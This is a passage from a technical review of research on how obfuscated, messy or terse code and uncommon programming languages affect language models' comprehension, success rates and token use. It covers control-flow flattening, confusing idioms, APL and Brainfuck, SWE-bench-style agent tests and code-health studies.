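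Two other studies also found that models respond to readability, but they reveal less about why. *Readability-Robust Code Summarization via Meta Curriculum Learning* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models wrote worse summaries of hard-to-read code. In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, Simões and Venson (2025) found that nine models changed their quality ratings of Java classes after the researchers obscured names or removed comments, though a model can give code a low rating and still understand it.

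### Control flow

Companies that want to stop others from copying their software sometimes use control-flow flattening. A program cuts each function into pieces, puts the pieces inside one loop, and adds a variable that decides which piece runs next. Here is a function that adds up a list of prices:

```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for price in prices:
        result = result + price
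    return result
```

And here is a flattened version:

```python
def total(prices):
    state = 0
    while state != 3:
        if state == 0:
            result, i = 0, 0
            state = 1
        elif state == 1:
            state = 2 if i < len(prices) else 3
        elif state == 2:
            result, i = result + prices[i], i + 1
            state = 1
    return result
```

Both versions return 14 for prices of 5 and 9. The first loops once per price, but the second loops six times for the same two prices, and the reader has to track `state` to know which lines run next.

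Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, tested how much this kind of change impairs people's understanding of code. Fifty computer science students predicted the output of Python and JavaScript functions of fewer than 15 lines, using only pencil and paper. Each function came in five versions, and no student saw the same function twice. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, then gave the same functions to seven small models, using 21 differently worded prompts. The table compares the students' accuracy with that of the two best models.

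| | Original | Empty names | Misleading names | Altered control flow | Altered control flow and names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% | 34.2% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% | 56.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% | 37.6% | 33.0% |

Altered control flow lowered the scores of the students and both models by six to eight points. Misleading names lowered the models' scores by 11 or 12 points but the students' by only about two. The most experienced students did better with misleading names than with the original ones, although there were few of these students. Models trained to reason step by step tended to fail on the same functions as the students, while the other models did not.

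These figures are rough. The students gave 600 answers, about 120 per version, so even the fall from 40.5% to 31.1% could be partly chance. Their response times differed more clearly, averaging 140 seconds for the original code and about a minute longer for the altered versions. The study probably also underestimates how much names help people, because almost every version, including the original, called the function `myFunct`. The models tested have at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. The other five models scored below 24% on every version, too low to show much of an effect.

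Smaller changes to control flow do less harm. Across the 17 models in CodeCrash, replacing conditions with roundabout equivalents lowered scores by only 1.6 points on average, and adding code that never affects the result lowered them by 6.5. When Lam and colleagues combined both changes with placeholder names, scores fell by 14 points.

Models can also make mistakes when they try to clean up such code. *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* (2026) describes models that had to remove fake branches from programs. As the number of branches grew, DeepSeek-V2 and several Qwen models invented more code and sometimes left out important parts, even when they got the overall structure right. A team that hopes to have a model tidy up a tangled function later will need tests that can catch these errors.

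### Confusing idioms

The "atoms of confusion" that Gopstein and colleagues identified are much smaller than a flattened loop, often a single operator or number. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor, 2026) tested them on recent models in a C++ pilot study, using code from three widely used libraries. The models were GPT-5.3 in ChatGPT, Claude Haiku 4.5 in GitHub Copilot and, for predicting output only, Gemini Flash 3.5. For each atom, the models predicted the output of five programs that contained it and five equivalent programs that did not.

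| Idiom | Confusing version | Clearer version | Correct predictions out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in an unexpected base | `printf("%d",013)` | `printf("%d",11)` | ChatGPT fell from 5 to 2, Copilot from 5 to 4 |
| Missing braces | `if(V) F(); G();` | `if(V){F();} G();` | ChatGPT and Copilot each fell from 5 to 4 |
| Increment inside an assignment | `V1 = V2++;` | `V1 = V2; V2 += 1;` | No model did worse |
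| Comma operator | `V3 = (V1+=1, V1);` | `V1 += 1; V3 = V1;` | No model did worse |

With only five programs per idiom, a drop from 5 to 4 means very little. The result for number bases is more convincing because the same mistake turned up elsewhere. In C++, a number that starts with 0 is in base 8, so `013` means 11. When asked to explain code in words, ChatGPT and Copilot were correct for nearly every idiom, but only 90% of their explanations of code with base-8 numbers were correct, because they sometimes read these as ordinary decimals. Like a misleading name, `013` looks familiar but means something else. Unusual number formats also confused the students, some of whom answered "0x0" or just "I don't know" when the altered JavaScript contained numbers in base 16.

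People also struggle with increments and comma operators, which gave these models no trouble. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, found that programmers' brain activity tended to show confusion in the places where a model was least certain of the next token. So some of the code that confuses people is also hard for a model to predict, but the model can still give the right answer.

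The models were also better at removing confusing idioms than at adding them, which makes them useful for cleaning up old code. They had more trouble with changes that depend on the surrounding code, such as splitting a variable that serves two purposes. Van de Wetering and colleagues recommend that a developer review those changes.

### Do stronger models still have trouble?

Lam and colleagues found that larger and newer models generally coped better with altered code. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested 14 models, including three more recent commercial ones. The models predicted the output of small Python functions from a public benchmark. The researchers then replaced the names in the functions with common ones from other projects, or rewrote the code, for instance by turning one type of loop into another and adding code that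 does nothing.

Gemini 3 Pro fell only from 99.2% to 98.4% with the new names and to 95.8% on the rewritten code. GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, fell from 97.2% to 93.9% with the new names and to 87.9% on the rewritten code. GPT-5.2 started level with Gemini 3 Pro but dropped to about 76% in both cases.

It is doubtful that GPT-5.2 needs good names, because its score also fell when the code stayed the same. It dropped from 99% to 79.6% when the researchers changed only the inputs, and to 76.2% when they changed only the prompt, asking the model to watch for types and errors. The 99% seems to hold only for the exact published combination of program, input and prompt, so the model may have memorised the benchmark. Spiess and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 Nano is less prone to overfitting, which means learning training examples too closely. They ran the commercial models on default settings,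 and GPT-5.2 might do better with other settings.

Gemini 3 Pro's results are therefore better evidence of what a strong model can do. New names hardly affected it. Rewriting the code raised its error rate from under 1% to over 4%, which is small for one function but could add up over a long task. It was also the only one of the 14 models whose accuracy didn't fall when a function made more decisions before reaching its answer. The average accuracy of all 14 fell from 58.5% for runs with at most one decision to 33.7% for runs with more than 27.

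GPT-5.4 was similarly stable in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026), where it had to judge whether a refactoring (a change to how code is organised) had altered the code's behaviour. It was right 93.8% of the time on the first attempt, and rewriting the code further without changing its behaviour made almost no difference. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B was right 80.5% of the time and was nearly as stable. According to the study, these results don't rule out memorisation.

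Hard-to-read code can still confuse models on harder tasks. *Capture the Flags* (2026) tested frontier models of early 2026 on security puzzles, in which an agent has to find hidden text by exploiting a weakness in a program. The models were much less successful when the programs had been rewritten in several ways at once without changing their behaviour, and setting the models to reason harder usually made little or no difference. These deliberate, combined rewrites went beyond ordinary untidiness.

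For short programs, then, the effect on accuracy seems to shrink as models improve, at least when the code contains everything they need. But models can need more tokens to stay accurate. The reasoning models in CodeCrash handled most changes better than the other models, but used two to three times as many tokens when the text contradicted the code. One of them, QwQ-32B, produced more than 12,000 unnecessary tokens in response to a false hint. Structural changes seem to add far fewer tokens. The small models that Le, Nguyen and Nguyen tested used an average of 911 reasoning tokens for correct answers on the original code and 976 on code with altered control flow, an increase of 7%.

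## Can models work well in terse or uncommon programming languages?

The programs in those experiments were in popular languages such as Python, Java and C++. Even when the researchers rewrote them in odd ways, the models had seen a great deal of code in the same language. A team that chooses a rare language, or invents its own, gives up some of that advantage.

Code in a terse or uncommon language may be hard for a model because it is dense, packing many operations into each line, or because the model's training data included little code like it. These often go together, but not always. For example, regular expressions, the patterns that programs use to search text, are dense but very common. A company's private configuration language may be as readable as English but appear nowhere on the internet.

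### One computation in APL and Python

APL, which dates from the 1960s, has a single symbol for each common operation on lists and tables. J and K are later languages in the same family. This line of APL builds an identity matrix, a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

```
3 3⍴1,3⍴0
```

APL works through the line from right to left. The symbol `⍴` fills a given shape with values, so `3⍴0` is a list of three zeros. The comma joins a 1 to the front, which gives 1 0 0 0. Finally, `3 3⍴` fills three rows and three columns with those four numbers, starting again whenever they run out. Because the list is one number longer than a row, each 1 lands one place further to the right:

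```
1 0 0
0 1 0
0 0 1
```

A Python programmer might write this instead:

```python
matrix = []
for row in range(3):
    line = []
    for column in range(3):
        line.append(1 if row == column else 0)
    matrix.append(line)
```

Someone who doesn't know Python could guess from `row == column` that the diagonal is special, while the APL contains no such clue. But the APL is a standard idiom that an experienced APL programmer would recognise at a glance, so it isn't obscure in the way that `f` is.

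Fewer characters don't always mean fewer tokens. The blog post *Which programming languages are most token efficient* counted the tokens in solutions to small exercises, using GPT-4's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). J averaged 70 tokens, but APL averaged 110, about the same as Clojure, a concise language that uses ordinary words. The tokenizer splits many APL symbols into several tokens each, whereas J uses only keyboard characters and writes the 3-by-3 identity matrix as `3 3$1,3$0`. J's advantage may not hold in practice, because the exercises were tiny and the count leaves out the tokens a model uses to reason and correct its mistakes.

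### Rarity or notation?

Comparing two dialects of SQL, the language for querying databases, gives a fairly clean test of whether models do better in languages they have seen more often. MySQL and Oracle SQL look much alike, but the exercise site LeetCode has one-fifteenth as many published solutions in Oracle SQL. HackerNoon's *Comparing LLMs' Coding Abilities Across Programming Languages* reports results for five models from 2025 on 321 exercises. All five did worse in Oracle SQL, by roughly 10 to 19 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash, which did best, scored 95.6% in MySQL and 85.7% in Oracle SQL. The dialects are too similar for density to explain the gap, but memorized answers might explain it, because most of the exercises are older than the models and MySQL solutions were easier to find.

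Models can do badly in a private language even if people find it easy to read. The software company Salesforce has a language for building chatbots, AgentScript, whose programs consist largely of English labels and instructions. *AgentScript-Eval* (2026) gave five models 100 real tasks in it, providing only a task description and any existing program. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 25%, and no model wrote a working chatbot from scratch. The plain English even caused mistakes. For example, the setting `require_user_confirmation` sounds harmless, but on a simple lookup it makes the chatbot ask the customer for permission.

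Deliberately odd languages are both rare and difficult. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave models the same 80 short problems in Python, JavaScript and five such languages. These included Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, each a single character, and Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The top models solved every problem in Python, but no model scored above 11.2% in any of the odd languages. Each prompt included full documentation, and adding three worked examples raised scores by less than a point on average. GitHub hosts about 340 times as many Python projects as Brainfuck projects, but Sharma and Chopra think the strange notation matters more than the shortage of examples.

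### Do documentation, compilers and tests close the gap?

Letting a model run its code helps far more than giving it a manual. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reused the problems in four of the odd languages but tested coding agents, which could keep files and run code any number of times. The table compares the two experiments for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. It also includes AgentScript and q, a terse relative of K that financial firms use. The q figures come from Rich's *How Coding Agents and Frontier Models Reshaped What's Possible in q*.

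| Language | Model | Without running code | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | GPT-5.4 | 0% | 100% |
| Brainfuck | GPT-5.4 | 2.5% | 98.8% |
| q | Several leading models | about 50% | over 80% |
| AgentScript | Claude Opus 4.8 | 25% | 33% |

GPT-5.4 solved only 6.2% of the Brainfuck problems even when it could see error messages and correct its program up to five times, though it had no other tools.

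When agents can test their code, awkward notation seems to be a bigger obstacle than a language's rarity, at least in short programs. Brainfuck has about 16 times as many public projects as Whitespace, but all six agents did worse in Brainfuck. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved every Whitespace problem but only 15% of the Brainfuck ones.

The strongest agents mostly avoided writing Brainfuck directly. They wrote Python programs that print it, much as people write readable source code and have a compiler produce machine code. For one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by itself, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500 bytes of output passed every test. In Python, the model could name a memory cell and reuse a function instead of keeping track of positions. When the researchers banned generators, Opus solved 27 of the 80 problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4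 solved 29, down from 79. These results suggest that readable notation is useful to models.

Describing this method to weaker models hardly helped. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without written advice, but 64 when the researchers gave it a library of working Python helper functions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, never solved more than seven.

Array languages show a similar pattern. In *Working with LLMs and Dyalog*, Kruger (2026) calls models' APL before November 2025 "abysmal" and says that newer models write passable APL that still looks rather like Python. He works for Dyalog, which makes an APL system, and his main advice is to let the model run APL. He gave Claude a dense expression that extends the identity matrix to any number of dimensions. Claude ran it piece by piece and explained it correctly in under two and a half minutes, while ChatGPT, which couldn't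 run it, gave a confident but nonsensical answer. Models may have improved more gradually than Kruger suggests, because Dyalog's slides from 2025 already describe Claude Opus 4.1 as "perfectly capable of explaining APL code".

KX, the company that sells q, has measured how well models write it. In August 2025, the best model solved 74% of KX's test problems when given ten tries at each. A year later, an agent running Claude Opus 5 solved 97.6%. Written guidance on common q mistakes raised GPT-5.5's score from 88.4% to 94.5% but made no difference to Opus 5's score. q was just as terse as before, so terseness alone can't have been what held models back. However, the test is public, and newer models may have trained on some of it. On a harder internal test, the best models succeed about 80% of the time, and Rich reports that agents still struggle to design complex systems.

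The gap in AgentScript was harder to close. In the best setup, 98% of Opus 4.8's programs compiled but only 37% passed every check, because a program can compile and still behave wrongly, for example by asking the user for permission at the wrong moment. One package of instructions and tools lowered Opus's score to 14%, less than half its score with no guidance. Opus reached 37% after the researchers reorganised a single guide so that the agent could look up details when it needed them.

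Even when agents succeed in a less common language, they may use more tokens. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) tested agents running five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, a language with far less public code than Python. Accuracy barely depended on the language, except that Gemma 4 did much worse in OCaml. But every model produced between 1.28 and 1.69 times as many tokens in OCaml as in Python for the same problem.

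The models used the extra tokens mainly for reasoning and corrections. On one problem, Gemma had the right algorithm from the start but made 14 unsuccessful revisions before it fixed an OCaml error. Other agents solved a problem in Python first and then translated the answer. Two of the models also used more tokens in Java, which is about as common as Python, so a language's rarity isn't the only cause.

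### Languages designed for models

Other researchers have tried to make a language suit the models. Their attempts stay close to Python, whereas Seemann imagined LLaMe as a completely new language.

An early one is SimPy, which Sun, Du and colleagues introduced in *AI Coders Are Among Us* (2024). They cut Python's grammar down to what a computer needs to read the code, removing line breaks, colons and other punctuation that only helps people, and replacing keywords such as `def` with single new tokens. Software can convert programs between Python and SimPy without changing what they do. With GPT-4's tokenizer, SimPy needed 10.4% fewer tokens than Python, which is not much better than the 6.5% that Pan and colleagues saved in Python just by removing the formatting.

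Models have to learn the new grammar, and the researchers had the resources to train only three small ones, with about a billion parameters or fewer. All three solved fewer problems within ten tries after training on SimPy alone than after training on Python. TinyLlama, for example, solved 9.8% after training on SimPy and 13.4% after training on Python. When it was trained on Python first and then on the same code in SimPy, it solved 14.0%, but it had trained on twice as much code as the Python-only model, which may explain the improvement.

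*Token Sugar* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) went further and shortened whole patterns of code. For instance, a loop that adds items to a list becomes one special token plus the names involved. The 799 abbreviations saved up to 15.1% of tokens, or 22.4% when combined with SimPy. Three small models trained on the shorthand were at most 0.6 points less accurate than models trained on ordinary code.

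GPT-4.1, which had no such training, correctly completed 94.5% of programs that began in ordinary Python, but only 51.2% of the same programs when they began in shorthand. Adding examples to the prompt raised this only to 54.9%. Since the programs were the same, the unfamiliar notation must have caused the drop. Results from the trained models, though those models were weak, suggest that dense notation does little harm once a model has been trained on it.

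Such designs have aims besides saving tokens. The model in *Grammar-Based Code Representation* (2025) generates a series of grammar rules, which software then turns into ordinary code. *Agent-Native by Design* (2026) presents Jac, an extension of Python for programs that call language models. The part of a program that deals with the model is 1.8 to 8.7 times shorter in Jac than with OpenAI's standard toolkit, and coding agents needed less effort to write it.

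People need a converter to read code written in SimPy or the shorthand. The savings will be smaller for a coding agent than for a model that only writes functions, because code is only part of what an agent reads and writes.

### Private languages and popular tools

Many companies have a framework or mini-language that nobody else uses, which both new employees and models have to learn. Some evidence suggests that AI reduces this burden. GPT-5.4 learned to use four very strange languages well enough to solve nearly every problem, and KX's engineers say that agents now write substantial parts of their q software under expert direction. The AgentScript results are also less discouraging for a company with plenty of existing code. Models solved up to 53% of the tasks that involved improving a working chatbot, even without running it, but never more than 17% of those that required a new one,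 even as agents with guidance.

But popular languages leave a company with more models to choose from. The six agents that worked in the odd languages all score between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real problems from popular Python projects, but their averages in the odd languages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%. *AoC 2025 LLM benchmark recap* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 solved programming puzzles in 12 languages without a failure, while weaker models had trouble with the less familiar ones. A team that uses Python can therefore give routine work to a cheap model, but a team with a rare language may need one of the best. The gap may also close more slowly for small languages, since, as Kruger points out, AI companies have no real incentive to improve their models' APL.

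A private language now seems practical if agents can run it, tests check what its programs do, and there is working code to copy. It is hard to justify if its main benefit is brevity, because extra reasoning and failed attempts can easily use up the tokens saved in the program. A team that mainly wants its own vocabulary can often get it from a library of well-named Python functions. The same kind of help let Sonnet solve five times as many Brainfuck problems.

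## Does messy code make coding agents fail, or only cost more?

Unlike most of the models that read short programs, a coding agent can search a codebase, run the tests and correct its own mistakes. Messy code could still make the agent complete fewer tasks, or complete just as many but use more tokens.

Staff at SonarSource and CodeScene wrote or co-wrote the three main studies. Both companies sell tools that measure code quality, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

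### Six codebases in two versions

A fair test needs two codebases that do the same thing and differ only in how clean the code is. Such pairs rarely exist, so Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) built six for *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* Both work at SonarSource, and they treated code as cleaner if the company's analysis program, SonarQube, found fewer violations of its rules, which cover problems such as duplicated logic, dead code and overly complicated functions.

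Three of the pairs started as clean codebases that SonarSource keeps private, so Claude can't have trained on them. One agent got the software and its tests running, a second looked for directories worth degrading, and a third made them worse. The third agent merged helper functions into the code that called them, copied logic, added dead code and sometimes combined several modules into one file. It reran the tests after each round, and rounds that broke them didn't count. The aim was code that a team might have written without code review, not sabotage.

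The other three pairs started as the open-source projects BCEL, Genie and CKAN. The agents fixed the violations that SonarQube listed in them. They deleted commented-out code, removed branches that could never run and split up some very large functions, but did not split a few of the largest.

The codebases have between 26,000 and 137,000 lines. SonarQube found 94 violations in the clean version of one private codebase and 2,825 in the degraded version. In Genie, the cleanup reduced violations from 1,262 to 152. But complexity per thousand lines fell by only 5% to 9% in the three open-source projects, so these pairs mostly test the effect of minor untidiness.

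Trivedi and Schmitt then prepared 33 tasks by selecting and editing drafts written by agents. Each description says what the software should do but names no files or functions, so the agent has to find where to make the change. Hidden tests check the software's external behavior. Before using a task, the researchers confirmed that a sample solution passed the tests in both versions of the code and that the unchanged code failed them.

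Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each task ten times on each version of the code, for a total of 660 trials. It received no hint that the experiment was about code quality. On average, its work passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code, so the mess didn't make it fail more often. But on the cleaner code it used 7.1% fewer input tokens and 8.5% fewer output tokens, and it returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt interpret these returns as a sign of uncertainty about an earlier edit.

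The table shows how the results on cleaner code differed from those on messier code for each type of task.

| Type of task | Tasks | Hidden tests passed | Input tokens | Returns to edited files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in two or more modules | 14 | −2.6 points | −10.7% | −51% |
| Changes around one very complicated function or class | 13 | +0.1 points | +1.8% | −20% |
| Simple changes where both versions are identical | 6 | 0 | +3.8% | −75% |
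| All tasks | 33 | −0.9 points | −7.1% | −34% |

The third row is a control, where the relevant code was the same in both versions. The agent still used 3.8% more input tokens in the "cleaner" version, so chance alone can produce a difference more than half the size of the main result. The 75% drop in that row comes from three extra visits to files during a single task.

Token use varied widely between attempts at the same task on the same code. Among ten such attempts, the highest input token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. For one CKAN task, attempts on the cleaner code used between 1.4 million and 10.6 million tokens. To reduce this noise, the researchers dropped attempts more than 50% above or below the median, which removed about a tenth of them.

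The version that used fewer tokens also varied by task. Excluding the controls, the cleaner code used anywhere from 47% fewer tokens to 44% more, with a median of 4.5% fewer. It used fewer tokens in 16 of the 27 tasks. If each version were equally likely to use fewer, the cleaner code would still do so in at least 16 tasks more than a fifth of the time. The overall saving is larger than the median partly because the researchers added up the tokens across tasks, which gives more weight to tasks that use more tokens. A small average saving seems likely, but a team couldn't count on it for any particular task.

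### One cleanup that helped and one that didn't

BCEL, a library for working with compiled Java programs, can print a program's instructions in readable form. One task was to add a note to each instruction showing its effect on the stack, where a running program keeps temporary values. In the messier version, two functions each handled all the instructions in a single list of cases several hundred lines long. The cleanup cut each function to about two dozen lines that pass the work to about ten named helpers.

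On the cleaner version, the agent used 35% fewer input tokens, opened 25% fewer files and took 32% fewer turns. It saved tokens because it could search for the relevant helper and go straight to it, not because the files were shorter. One file was about the same length as before, and another was longer. Names seem to matter here for the same reason as in the Face/Off experiments, where a model found programs less reliably once their names were removed.

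The Genie task was to limit how many jobs can be active on a group of computers. The cleanup had moved some surrounding code into helper functions but left the main launch logic unchanged. The file was about as long as before, but its code was spread over more functions, and the agent used 8% more input tokens. Trivedi and Schmitt warn that a difference of around 10% on a single task may be noise, so it's safer to conclude that this cleanup didn't help than that it did harm.

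This may also explain why the tasks around complicated functions saved no tokens overall. Splitting up such a function may leave the agent with less to work out in each place but more places to visit. It opened 11% more files in the cleaner versions of those tasks. Splitting code seems to help an agent when it can use the new names to find the right part, and much less when it still has to read all the parts.

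The cleaner version of a codebase sometimes has far more comments, which makes the two versions harder to compare. In one private codebase, it had 8,205 more lines of them. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment on four pairs after making the comments in both versions as similar as possible. They mostly removed banners, long descriptions of internal functions and comments that repeated the next line. In the private codebase, agents had used 1.2% more input tokens on the cleaner version, but they now used 18% fewer. Part of this reduction came from the shorter files, and adjusting for length lowered it to 13%. A second pair went from 1.3% more to 8.5% fewer, while the two pairs that already had similar amounts of comments changed little.

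This follow-up had only five attempts per task and version and involved a lot of manual editing, but it suggests that comments that add no information offset some of the token savings from clean code. It isn't evidence against comments that record facts missing from the code, like the one that could have helped Claude with the Vendetect crash.

The main experiment may have missed some failures. The agent passed more than 90% of the tests in both versions, so cleaner code had little room to improve the results. The hidden tests also covered only the requested change, so they could have missed anything else the agent broke. The researchers left out a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, because it passed too few tests for a useful comparison of token use. Its pass rates would still have been interesting, since a weaker model is the most likely to fail because of messy code.

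### Refactoring breaks unhealthy code more often

An agent can add a feature without changing most of the existing code, but refactoring gives it more chances to break something. In a January 2026 study, Borg and colleagues, two of whom work at CodeScene, measured how often agents break code when they refactor it.

The researchers selected 5,000 Python programs of 60 to 120 lines from programming contests. About half were healthy, with a CodeHealth score of at least 9. They asked each model to rewrite a program to make it easier to maintain, then ran the contest problem's tests. If any test failed, they counted the program as broken. To save money, they gave Anthropic's systems only 1,000 of the programs.

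| Model | Healthy programs broken | Unhealthy programs broken | Difference in points | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 19.3% | 27.8% | 8.6 | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 35.9% | 47.0% | 11.2 | 24% |
| GLM-4-32B | 39.9% | 50.0% | 10.2 | 20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 59.4% | 15.1 | 25% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 53.5% | 62.8% | 9.3 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% | 2.7 | 17% |
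| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 5.2% | 1.4 | 27% |

All five mid-sized models broke healthy programs significantly less often than unhealthy ones, by 9 to 15 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Even for the mid-sized models, CodeHealth is a poor predictor of whether a model will fail on a particular program. The researchers tried to predict failures from CodeHealth, program length and how uncertain the model was about each next token. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored between 0.54 and 0.57. CodeHealth was the most useful of the three. It was almost unrelated to the model's uncertainty, although Abdelsalam and colleagues had found that models tend to be uncertain in the places that confuse programmers. An average over a whole file may hide those places.

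### Does a better model remove the penalty?

Sonnet 4.5 may be good enough to refactor unhealthy code as reliably as healthy code, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. With about 500 programs in each group and roughly 15% of them broken, the comparison can't reliably detect a difference smaller than about six percentage points. If Sonnet had refactored all 5,000 programs, a difference of 2.7 percentage points would have been significant. Sonnet also failed less often as CodeHealth rose, as the mid-sized models did.

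However, the data rule out a large penalty for Sonnet on unhealthy code. The 95% confidence interval runs from 7.1 points in favour of healthy code to 1.6 points against it, which excludes even the smallest difference among the mid-sized models, 8.6 points.

Both explanations could be partly right. A better model breaks fewer programs of either kind, so the percentage-point gap between healthy and unhealthy code shrinks even if the relative risk of unhealthy code stays the same. Sonnet broke 17% fewer healthy programs than unhealthy ones, a slightly larger relative difference than Granite's. Granite's result was statistically significant because Granite refactored more programs and broke far more of them.

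Claude Code's failure rate was low mostly because it changed so little. In about two-thirds of the programs that still worked, the CodeHealth score stayed the same, because the agent had mainly renamed variables and tidied the formatting. It produced a working program with a better score in 19% of the healthy cases and 25% of the unhealthy ones. When the researchers used Sonnet directly, the figures were 50% and 69%. Claude Code also couldn't test its work, because the researchers had switched off its ability to run commands. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent can restructure bad code.

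Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026), in *From Cosmetic to Structural*, pushed an agent to make bigger changes. They used 24,620 contest programs in C++, Java and Python, including many with lower scores than those in the January study. An agent running Qwen3-Coder-30B refactored every program twice, once unaided and once with a CodeScene tool that lists the faults in a file. It had no access to the tests either time.

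Without the tool, the agent's most common edit was renaming a variable. With it, splitting up functions rose from 6% to 45% of the agent's edits in Java. The share of Java programs that passed all their tests fell from 77.2% to 68.6%, but the share that both worked and ended up healthier rose from 33.6% to 54.8%.

That benefit depended on the initial state of the code. For programs that scored below about 4.9 in C++ or 7.1 in Python, the tool made a working improvement less likely, because the agent broke too many of them. The Python figure is rough because few Python programs scored that low. The result suggests that a mid-sized model is least reliable on the code that most needs refactoring, at least when it has no tests to run.

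In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026), Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues at three American universities and Microsoft tested stronger models on real projects. They took 54 reported problems from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. They rewrote the code around each problem without changing what it did, then compared how often agents fixed the problem in the original and rewritten versions.

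For each new version, a program picked three of 14 kinds of rewriting at random and applied them to 70% of the suitable places in the files it had chosen. Some kinds resemble changes a programmer might make, such as swapping the two branches of an if-statement or renaming local variables. Others are deliberately strange, such as adding functions that never run but have names from the problem report, so that an agent searching for those names also finds useless code.

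The four models were Claude Opus 4.5, Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. Each ran in two agent programs, mini-SWE agent and OpenCode, on two benchmarks, which makes 16 combinations. Success rates fell by up to 6.7 percentage points, and the drop was significant in six of the combinations. Token costs rose by up to 23% and the number of steps by up to 9.9%, even when the success rate hardly changed.

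More capable models weren't reliably less sensitive to the rewriting. Within the same agent program, Opus 4.5 sometimes lost more performance than weaker models. Qwen was among the most stable models on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE agent, but the least stable in OpenCode. Mini-SWE agent, the simpler program, tended to be less sensitive to the rewriting.

These drops may overstate the harm from ordinary messy code. A small number of problems accounted for most of the effect, and some of the rewriting was so odd that agents noticed it. When Mahmud and colleagues didn't limit how many files received decoy code, agents often discarded the changes and restored the original version. But because the rewriting was random, someone who deliberately chose the changes that most confuse an agent could cause larger drops.

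Stronger models therefore seem to fail less often overall, but how code is written still seems to affect their results. Sonnet 4.6 did about as well on messy code that a team might plausibly produce as on cleaner code, while misleading or very unusual code could still make Opus 4.5 fail. Newer flagship models may do better, but none of these studies tested them.

### What unhealthy code adds to a review

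Agents also review code, and the effort of reading it is easier to see there. Developers usually submit changes as a pull request, which someone reviews before the changes are added to the project. In October 2026, Gullstrand Heander and colleagues, one of whom works at CodeScene, published a study of 465 pull requests that coding agents had written in 246 open-source projects.

Four agents reviewed each pull request, one each for security, performance, design and logic. A fifth then fixed the problems they reported. The researchers ran this process with three models and compared the total tokens used with the CodeHealth of the changed files. They controlled for the number of changed lines, the programming language and the project, and registered their hypothesis and method before seeing any results.

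All three models used fewer tokens to review and fix healthier code. The last two columns compare a typical unhealthy pull request (score 2.8) with a typical healthy one (score 9.7).

| Model | Fewer tokens per CodeHealth point | Fewer tokens across 6.9 points | Approximate saving per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 21.8% | 91,000 tokens |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4.8% | 28.9% | 134,000 tokens |
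| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.1% | 35.0% | 360,000 tokens |

The savings compound, so you can't simply multiply 3.5% by 6.9. Each extra point multiplies the number of tokens by 0.965, and over 6.9 points this gives

0.965^6.9 ≈ 0.782,

or 21.8% fewer tokens.

The same calculation magnifies the uncertainty. Sonnet 5's saving per point could be anywhere from 0.1% to 6.8%, so the saving across 6.9 points could be anywhere from less than 1% to 38%. Qwen's result is statistically significant only if the analysis includes 103 pull requests in which a reviewing agent got stuck and had to be stopped. The researchers had decided in advance to include such cases, because a stuck agent costs money too.

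It also isn't clear how much a more capable model would save. None of the three models tested is its maker's most powerful, and Sonnet 5 showed the weakest link with CodeHealth in this study but the strongest in an earlier pilot with 45 pull requests.

Reviews accounted for about 85% of the tokens in a typical pull request. On unhealthy code, the agents took more turns and generally used more tokens per turn, but wrote about as many comments as on healthy code. Each comment on a typical healthy pull request therefore used 30% to 42% fewer tokens than one on an unhealthy pull request of the same size.

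Nobody checked whether the comments were correct. The agents may have missed more problems in the unhealthy code, or they may have found more serious ones, so the study can't show whether the reviews got worse.

Fixes took more tokens in files with complicated functions or conditions, but duplicated code made no clear difference. This fits Seemann's suggestion that duplication might be less of a problem for models than for people. The support is weak because the agent had to fix the reported problems but didn't have to keep every copy of the code the same.

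### Bad structure or just long files?

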